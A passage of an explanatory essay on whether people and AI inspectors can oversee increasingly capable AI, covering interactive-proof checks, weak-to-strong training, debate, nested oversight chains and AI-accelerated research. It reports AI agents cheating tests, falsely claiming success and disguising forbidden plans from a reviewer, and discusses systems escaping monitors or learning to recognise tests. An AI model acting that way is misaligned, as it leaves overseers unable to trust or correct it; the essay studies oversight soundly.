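These theorems mostly assume that the verifier makes no mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) examines a human verifier who gets tired and makes mistakes. A single AI argues for a claim. The person checks the claim's details one at a time, accepts it after enough successful checks, and rejects it as soon as one fails. The paper puts upper limits on the chance of accepting a false claim and the chance of rejecting a true one. Each extra check lowers the first chance but raises the second, because it gives the person another opportunity to make a mistake.

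One of their examples is a conference organiser who wants to know whether an AI's schedule has any conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 20 requirements, and she checks one of them at random each time. If exactly one requirement fails, each check has a 5% chance of finding it, so she needs 59 checks to bring the risk of missing it below 5%. Going through the list would take only 20. Random checks are a poor way to find a single fault, which was also the difficulty for the auditor who samples an AI's records.

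They work much better when one fault affects every check. Suppose an AI has multiplied two large tables of numbers, A and B, and claims that the answer is C. With 100 rows and columns, repeating the calculation takes a million multiplications. Instead, the inspector can make a random list r of zeros and ones and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 30,000 small operations. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such tests.

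The table shows what happens if the person does each check correctly 99% of the time and every mistake leads to a rejection. These assumptions are for illustration only.

| Review | Number of checks | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, random requirements | 59 | at most 5% | 55% |
| Schedule, every requirement once | 20 | 0% | 82% |
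| Multiplied tables, random tests | 5 | at most 3% | 95% |

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee against false claims holds whatever strategy the AI uses, so in principle the method works for a system of any ability. But someone has to know in advance how likely each check is to expose a false claim. Using random checks makes it possible to calculate this probability for schedules and multiplication, but nobody can calculate it for a question such as "are you planning to deceive us?" The theory also doesn't cover claims that aren't definitely true or false.

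Breaking an argument into small steps for people to judge can also fail. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied so much that the combined verdicts were unreliable. In their own simulations, Zhang and colleagues used a second AI instead of a human verifier. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for only some pairs of models.

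### Training a strong model on weak labels

A weak supervisor might get further by training a stronger model to do the checking. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this idea in 2023. They had a small model label examples, with some mistakes, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The larger model consistently did better than the small one, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization. In one case, they trained GPT-4 on language tasks using labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, which is four years older than GPT-4. When they changed the training to give more weight to GPT-4's own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5.

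A student can outdo its teacher if it has already learned the relevant concept and needs the labels only to identify it. Suppose a teacher sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and gets 20% wrong at random. The mistakes have no pattern for the student to learn, so the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is the right one. But if the teacher gets every sarcastic review wrong, the student can learn to make the same mistake.

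Later work supports this explanation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examined hundreds of copies of two families of open models, saved at different points in pre-training. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from ordinary text. Early copies did not outperform their weak teachers. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pre-training went on, and it was strongest where the models represented concepts as directions in their activations. In the paper's mathematical model, the student improves at first and then stops at a level that depends on the teacher's consistent errors.

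This is good news for inspectors whose mistakes are random, but people who label examples of honesty and deception will consistently label the lies that fool them as honest. A detector trained on their labels could learn what convinces people instead of what is true. The students in the experiments also had no reason to hide anything from their teachers.

### How well people judge a model that is usually right

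Researchers have tested debate mainly against consultancy, a simpler setup in which one AI argues for an answer, the wrong one half the time, and the judge can question it. In 2024 Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were stronger, because they agreed with stronger consultants more often even when those consultants were wrong.

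In the same year, Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate again did better than consultancy. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The results were mixed when everyone had the same information and the debaters were just cleverer than the judge, which is the situation an inspector of a smarter AI would often be in.

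In both experiments, judges who always believed a consultant would have been right only half the time. Real users know that their system is right much more often. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers, on which GPT-4 was 75% accurate. They told participants the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants first read arguments GPT-4 had written for both answers, and then everyone talked to it freely.

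Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. If a model is right three times out of four, losing three percentage points of accuracy on its right answers would cancel a gain of nine points on its wrong ones. An inspector might still want that trade, because approving one dangerous plan can do more harm than rejecting several good ones.

In a second study, participants received long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online, as a careful inspector should. Some also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, including the wrong ones.

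Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people working with an AI had outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The teams may have succeeded largely because people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If so, people were adding knowledge the model lacked rather than catching its errors by questioning it, and they will have less to add as models learn more.

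Better models are also harder to inspect because a larger share of an equally skilled inspector's objections will be mistaken. As a made-up example, suppose an inspector judges 90% of answers correctly, whether the model is right or wrong. If the model is right 75% of the time, three-quarters of the inspector's objections are justified. If the model is right 99% of the time, only about 8% are. A company would soon learn to overrule such an inspector, including when the inspector was right. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it can show exactly which step fails.

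## Can each generation of AI be trusted to inspect the next?

Human inspectors will fall further behind as models improve, but the last AI system they approved may be only slightly less capable than its successor. In nested oversight, people inspect the first system, and each approved system then inspects the next, more capable one. Hibbard expected AI systems to verify each other's designs in this way. Leike and Carlsmith have proposed that approved systems also do the research needed to make their successors safe.

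If each generation of AI inspected the next, the inspector would never be far behind the system it inspected, however far that system was beyond people. But if mistakes are likely enough at each step, a long chain of inspections will almost certainly contain one.

### Inspection as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how likely such a chain is to succeed by treating inspection as a game between two AI models. One tries to get away with something, and the other, the inspector, tries to stop it. Each has an Elo rating, like a chess player. The inspector's chance of winning is

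p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) ÷ 400))

where E_G is the inspector's rating and E_H is its opponent's. If the ratings are equal, the inspector wins half the time. An inspector 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game, and a model has a different rating in each role. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They expected skill at the game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level, a model cannot really play, so a little more ability makes no difference. Above that level, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed number of points to its game rating. Eventually the model plays as well as anyone can, and its rating stops rising.

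This pattern appeared in a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next number in that series, and finally 21. Once a model has discovered this, being more intelligent does not help.

They then tested models on four games that resemble inspection:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
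- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, while a third model narrates the events.

From the results, they calculated how often a chain of inspectors would succeed if the final system were 400 points more able than the first inspector. They divided the gap into the number of steps that gave the highest success rate.

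| Game | How skill changed as models became more able | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge improved and the debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improved, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improved, the one hiding the fault faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The monitor improved and the escaping AI mostly did not | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. A player acting at random would almost never win the other games. Success rates fall further as the gap grows beyond 400 points.

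The trends are more encouraging than the success rates. In three of the four games, the inspecting side gained more from extra ability than the side it was inspecting did. Even in Backdoor Code, where more of the abler models' faults worked as intended, inspectors caught the working ones just as often as those of weaker models. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing kinds of inspection in which the inspector starts with an advantage and gains more from intelligence than its opponent does.

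### Why smaller steps help only up to a point

Suppose that every extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, and that the final system is again 400 points more able than the first inspector. Let A be the inspector's advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. If the chain has n equal steps, each inspector faces a system 400 ÷ n points more able than itself. The chain succeeds only if every inspection does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

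P(n) = [1 ÷ (1 + 10^((400 ÷ n − A) ÷ 400))]^n

The table applies this formula to a game that favours the inspector by 400 points and to one that favours neither side.

| Number of steps | Each step, A = 400 | Whole chain, A = 400 | Each step, A = 0 | Whole chain, A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% | 31.7% | 3.2% |
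| 4 | 84.9% | 52.0% | 36.0% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 88.8% | about 31% | 44.3% | 0.03% |

When the game favours the inspector, crossing the gap in two steps works better than crossing it in one, but adding more steps makes failure more likely. Smaller steps make each inspection easier, but an inspector who gets a 400-point advantage from the game still beats an equally able opponent only about 91% of the time. No step can do better than that, however small, and each extra step is another chance to fail. When the game favours neither side, a single step is best, though it still fails ten times out of eleven.

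This is a problem for the argument that an inspector who can judge one version can also judge a slightly better one. Here the inspector usually can, but over many steps it becomes unlikely that every inspection will succeed. For a ten-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. By the same formula, the inspector would need an advantage of about 1,240 points over an equally able opponent.

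Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if developers keep repeating the process and a single failure means permanent loss of control. They calculate a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to one half. If each new version carried a 1% risk of such a failure, the half-life would be 69 versions (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). A developer that released a version every month would reach that point in less than six years.

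### How far to trust the numbers

The calculation shows how errors build up, but it poorly predicts how often a real chain would fail. One reason is that Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer. A model can gain votes by being friendlier or formatting its answers better, without becoming better at hiding a fault or finding one.

Engels and colleagues tested models that ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points, a spread of only 274, so they had to extend their fitted lines beyond their data to estimate success at a gap of 400. They also assumed that neither side would reach the point where more intelligence stops helping. If deceivers reached it first, as players of the counting game eventually do, inspectors could catch up.

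They tested single inspections and then multiplied the results to estimate how a chain would perform. Multiplying is correct only if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Suppose ten inspections each have a 90% chance of success. If they are independent, all ten succeed 35% of the time. But if they all depend on one tool that either works on this family of models or doesn't, they will succeed or fail together, and the chance that all ten succeed could be as high as 90%. Shared strengths would therefore make a chain safer than the multiplied estimate suggests.

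The formula also counts a chain as failed after one mistake. In practice, someone might discover the mistake before it did much harm, for example because regulators still used older inspectors or the flawed system failed at something obvious. If each of ten inspections misses a problem 10% of the time, but someone catches half of the missed problems in time, the chain's chance of success rises from 35% to about 60% (0.95^10).

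The mistake would be hard to repair if it put a dishonest system in charge of the next inspection. That system might approve a successor because they shared an aim, and hide evidence that would expose them both. Regulators could protect themselves by having several different systems inspect each version and having people check some of the results. The games offer little evidence about this, because the deceivers were ordinary models told to play a part.

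### A reasoner that has to trust its successor

Even an inspector that never made a reasoning error might be unable to approve a successor as strong as itself. Researchers at MIRI studied this problem in the 2010s, long before AI systems could inspect their successors.

Vinge's point means that an agent designing a smarter one must approve it without knowing how it will act. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers could not foresee its moves but understood how it searched for them. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares examined how an AI could reason as reliably about future versions of itself, even far more intelligent ones.

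*Tiling Agents* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes a difficulty for an AI that takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action is safe. To build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, the AI must first prove that building it is safe. It cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, so it needs to prove that whenever the successor proves an action is safe, the action really is safe. Since the successor's proofs use T, the AI has to prove from T that T's own proofs of safety are trustworthy.

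A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. If such a set of axioms, T, proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P itself. An AI that reasoned from T and could prove that all its proofs of safety were correct could therefore "prove" that every action was safe, including dangerous ones. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

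Löb's theorem follows from one that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which says that axioms of this kind can prove their own consistency only if they are inconsistent. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Add the axiom "P is false" to T.
2. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove P, because otherwise P would be true.
3. If T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency.
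4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. Since "P is false" contradicts T, T proves P.

An AI could get around the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. But that successor would have to give its own successor still weaker axioms, and so on. The first AI might start with axioms strong enough for 100 generations, but each generation could prove less than the one before, even though the goal was to build better reasoners.

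An AI could also trust its successors without proof. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the danger of this as the procrastination paradox. Suppose a machine has to press a button at some point, and each day it trusts that tomorrow's version will do it. The machine never presses the button, even though its reasoning is consistent.

The obstacle matters less for today's AI systems, which do not wait for a proof before they act. Regulators could also accept an inspector's estimate that a successor is 99.9% likely to be safe, rather than a proof. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper sketches conditions under which such agents would preserve their own way of making decisions. But errors can still build up along a chain of inspectors that rely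 on probabilities, as Engels and colleagues' formula shows.

The theory also assumes an easier situation than most inspectors will face. An AI that improves itself can at least try to keep its own goals, but a newly trained successor is a different agent whose goals the inspector has to discover. Solving the Löbian obstacle would let the inspector trust the successor's reasoning, but would not reveal those goals.

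### Honest inspectors and unnoticed errors

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that a chain of AIs doing research could fail even if none of them was dishonest. It considers a plan in which each AI agent works with people to gather evidence about whether the next agent is secretly pursuing its own aims. If the evidence is reassuring enough, the next agent goes into use and helps to assess its successor.

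If the agents find no way to make a successor safe, developers will at least know. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned that everyone will wrongly believe the work has succeeded. Developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how much that evidence shows about the new system. There is no clear way to check whether such a judgement is right, and an AI that learns from people's ratings can learn their consistent mistakes.

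Even sound pieces of evidence can add up to a false conclusion. Suppose an inspector starts with a 50% suspicion that the next agent is scheming, and ten research papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, the suspicion falls to about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,025. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how AI systems think, and therefore provide no more evidence than one paper, the suspicion should fall only to 33%. (These numbers are invented.)

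People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's to be harder to spot. Training rewards the AI for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some will also be unlike human errors, such as giving a test file a name that might reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher is unlikely to do. AI agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and copies of one model will tend to share the same blind spots.

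Today's errors are often easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But a system working on harder questions may make less obvious mistakes.

In science, later experiments usually correct bad judgements, but if inspectors wrongly approve a powerful AI, there might be no time to correct the mistake. If the AI will help inspect its successor, they must judge whether people will be able to check its research, as well as whether it is safe to use.

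Debate and similar methods could help people judge some of the smaller questions. But Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods do not correctly combine uncertain answers when they depend on one another. They suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative experiments that people could check. Another proposal is to have one AI hide errors in a collection of papers and see whether a human team with AI help can find them.

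Their argument gives regulators a good reason to doubt a reassuring report, but it does not show how often such reports would be wrong. Research by people alone has many of the same weaknesses, and it might also be too slow to keep up.

### AI researchers with a known target

AI does much better when it can measure its success. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced known safety failures in language models with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

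*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader test at Anthropic. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, power seeking and flattering agreement with users' mistakes. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared their results.

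The agents never saw the test questions. A separate program measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

For example, a model that was honest in 40% of cases before training and 89% afterwards would have closed about 82% of the gap to 100%. The program combined results from three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

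The agents reduced all ten failures but did not eliminate them. Their best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), 82% for deception, 41% for power seeking and 26% for flattery. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not known about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

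The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven problems the humans attempted. The comparison favored the agents, because they could improve their methods after seeing the results and the humans could not. Chen and colleagues take the agents' success as evidence that AI can suggest promising methods for people to refine.

One experiment came closer to nested oversight. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, and using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

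This shows that a weaker model can improve a stronger one, at least when the difference is small (the two scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability). But Sonnet was training Opus, not deciding whether it was safe. Sonnet also chose its methods by their scores on Petri, an automated tool that tests models in staged conversations. The comparison with the released model used Petri too, and someone still had to decide what Petri should test for.

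Some of the agents in the main experiments cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed, or 2.4%. Most of these were attempts to submit the same model again in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best came from cheating. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model's bad intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

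### What a known target leaves untested

Bowkis and colleagues' warning and Anthropic's results are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose problems that benchmarks could measure partly to reduce the effect of flawed human judgement, and they say their results may not extend to research that is harder to check. Inspecting a successor requires finding failures that nobody has listed, deciding which ones matter, and judging whether all the evidence together is enough.

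A new failure may have no benchmark because earlier models never showed it, or showed it in a form too minor to be worth measuring. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, an audit of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999^1,000). At a million conversations a day, the model would do it about 100 times daily.

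Other failures may appear only when a model works alone for days. In the main experiments, each method needed about 30 minutes of training, so the agents could try more than a hundred methods for most problems. They could try far fewer if each test took a week, and Chen and colleagues worry that safety would then improve more slowly than capability. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers might well do after correcting a model.

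The deception benchmarks measured only whether a model under pressure would say something it knew to be false, so a model could pass them and still have hidden aims. In the experiment on Opus 4.8, the researchers rejected methods that made the model more likely to recognise tests, but that safeguard would not expose a model that already recognised them.

Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to predict the failures of the next generation from what developers knew about the current one. Developers could test it on past models, whose later failures they already know. If its predictions were good, inspectors would know better where to look, though the AI might still miss failures unlike any in its training data.

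The AI auditor in the AuditBench experiments did not know what it was looking for, and with its best tool it succeeded in 58% of its attempts. If each inspection in a chain independently had that chance of success, two in a row would both succeed only about a third of the time.

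## Are the steps between versions small and slow enough to inspect?

Gradual development helps inspectors only if each version is similar enough to the last that what they learned from it still applies, and if they have time to examine it before the next one arrives. A company could meet just one of these conditions by releasing a slightly better model every week, too fast for anyone to inspect, or by waiting five years and then releasing a system that works on a different principle. So regulators need to know how much more capable each version is, whether it is still the same kind of system, and how many months they have to inspect it.

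### How much each version adds

Progress over several years is hard to measure with one test, because new models soon get full marks on easy tests and old models fail everything on hard ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen in nearly a straight line, by about 14 points a year.

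Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new model beat the previous best score about every 53 days, by 2 points on average. That is about the gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Sonnet 5 helped to correct. The largest step, at the end of 2024, was 6 points. The uncertainty range for a recent leading model is also about 6 points wide, so a typical step could partly be measurement error.

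METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The last figure depends on the choice of tasks, and was 109 days with METR's older set. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take them. Its 95% interval for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to more than twelve.

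Successive doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. It found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By METR's estimates, models covered most of the easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. If Fithian is right, each doubling since then has required a larger gain in ability than the earlier ones did, so a constant doubling time would mean that progress had accelerated.

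### When the kind of system changes

The clearest qualitative change in recent years was the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several ways of describing progress since 2023. On three of four measures, the best fit was two separate trend lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models.

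On the Epoch index, the two lines are about 4.7 points apart in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At the earlier rate of about 6 points a year, that gap equals roughly nine months of progress. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, and by that standard this one was small. Yet it caused the language-model judges of mathematical ability to fail, and there was little sign in the index that an inspection method was about to stop working.

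The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and reward because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data to compare. None of the four tracks how well a model recognises a test or hides a fault, so inspectors who rely on them have to assume that those skills improve at a similar pace.

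### A smooth index and a sudden jump

Scores on a single test can rise far more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software.

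The index rose smoothly through the same months. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%, has an index value of 155. Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30% on the games in July, has a value of 162, slightly below Epoch AI's trend line for that date.

Both results can be real. The index combines many tests, so a jump on one barely moves it. Steady improvement can also look sudden in a success rate when a task requires many correct steps in a row. Suppose a game takes 50 moves and a single wrong move loses it. A player who chooses correctly 90% of the time wins 0.5% of games (0.9^50), and one who chooses correctly 99% of the time wins about 61%.

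Nobody has shown that this explains the ARC-AGI-3 scores, but their growth does look steadier when they are expressed as odds. The odds of success were 1 to 199 in March, about 3 to 7 in July and about 5 to 3 in September, growing roughly threefold a month in both periods. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, and nobody could have known in March that the growth would continue.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and on the same day it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works. The model was the same in both tests, so a regulator who counted only new models as steps would have missed this one.

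### How steady improvement can defeat an inspection

The arithmetic of the 50-move game also applies to a system that is trying to get past inspectors. Suppose the inspectors run 50 independent checks for a hidden fault and reject the system if any check finds it. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens as the system gets better at escaping each check.

| Chance of escaping each check | Checks that catch it, on average | Chance of passing the whole inspection |
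|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 97% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Between the first row and the fourth, the system's skill at escaping a check rises from 90% to 99%, and the inspection goes from almost always catching it to usually missing it. A regulator who recorded only passes and failures would see the early systems fail and the later ones pass, and might conclude that the developers had fixed the fault.

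A regulator who also recorded how many checks caught each system would see that number fall from 5 to 2.5 to 1.5 while the inspection still usually worked. This is the best argument for small steps, because a developer that went straight from the first row to the fourth would give inspectors no intermediate results. Inspectors could collect these numbers by planting faults, without waiting for a real case.

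The warning would fail if a system escaped all 50 checks because it had learned to recognise tests. The count could then drop from 5 to 0 between one version and the next, even if general ability rose by only 2 points on the index.

### Inspection against the clock

Inspectors also need to finish while the system they are examining still matters. Newsroom America says that the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months in METR's original plot. Suppose an inspection takes six months. At that rate, the horizon will have grown by a factor of 2^(6 ÷ 4), or about 2.8, by the end. The next table shows the same calculation for other inspections and for METR's slowest and fastest doubling times.

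| Length of the inspection | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.05 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 16 weeks | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 2.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 4.2 times |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that the models it had on 15 July were safe in this respect. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR published the review on 5 November, so if it had found the July models dangerous, its warning would have come 16 weeks late. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, according to the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its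 own development?*

The problem with quicker tests, such as METR's time-horizon measurements, is instead that there are not enough people to run them on every model. In mid-August 2026, METR's tracker still listed no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, which all came out in April. A version of GPT-5.5 had set a new record on the Epoch index at its release, so at least one step at the frontier went unmeasured on METR's scale for almost four months.

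Inspection can fall behind even when nobody is hiding anything. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents problems in optimisation and physical science, with no starting ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and proofs that the two researchers expect to take months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They also warn that any safeguard an institution designs around today's models will take effect only after newer models have replaced them.

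Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that evidence of what a model cannot do goes out of date, while later models usually keep the abilities that earlier ones have shown. Slow inspection therefore does the most damage to an approval based on a system being too weak to do harm. A report of a dangerous ability would still be useful months later, because the system's successor would probably have it too.

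If regulators made developers wait for each inspection, longer inspections would make the rule more expensive and more tempting to evade, but they would not make the findings out of date.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The table assumes that progress continues at a constant pace, but it may not, because AI now does part of the research that produces better AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The company produced these figures itself, using ratings made by its own models.

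A large share of the work does not necessarily mean a large gain in speed. If the 26% had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Anthropic also said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

Two months later, METR published an outside estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports. In one year, the company had made about two years of progress at its old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration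 to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that number, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The acceleration is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single step up at Claude Mythos and no other change in the trend. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5 because METR included models the company had not released. Regulators who inspect only models headed for public release could therefore misjudge the pace of development and the size of the next step.

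METR lists reasons to doubt its own figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. METR thinks the true figure for well-defined tasks is between 1.3 and 3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

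In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these estimates little weight. It had criticised a similar survey in May, when it concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claims about automated research (METR, 2026). That report also left out the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR says this is roughly what happened, because Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant.

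Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for this. The company meets it when its progress reaches, or it expects its progress to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. We can't tell from a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 whether the company has passed a threshold of 2, so a rule of this kind should specify who decides when the evidence is this close.

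Naam describes a much slower pace of progress in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data OpenAI has published on the research tasks its models complete inside the company. The length of tasks they complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. Naam argues that real work is messier than test tasks, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening. He uses little data from Anthropic because it has not published the same detail.

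Naam's findings and METR's conflict less than they seem to. Naam looks at how long a task AI can finish by itself, while METR measured how fast a company improves its models when people and AI work together. An assistant that cannot finish a week's work alone can still save its user many hours. Naam's data are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run the whole process of improving models, but they do not show that the process is slow.

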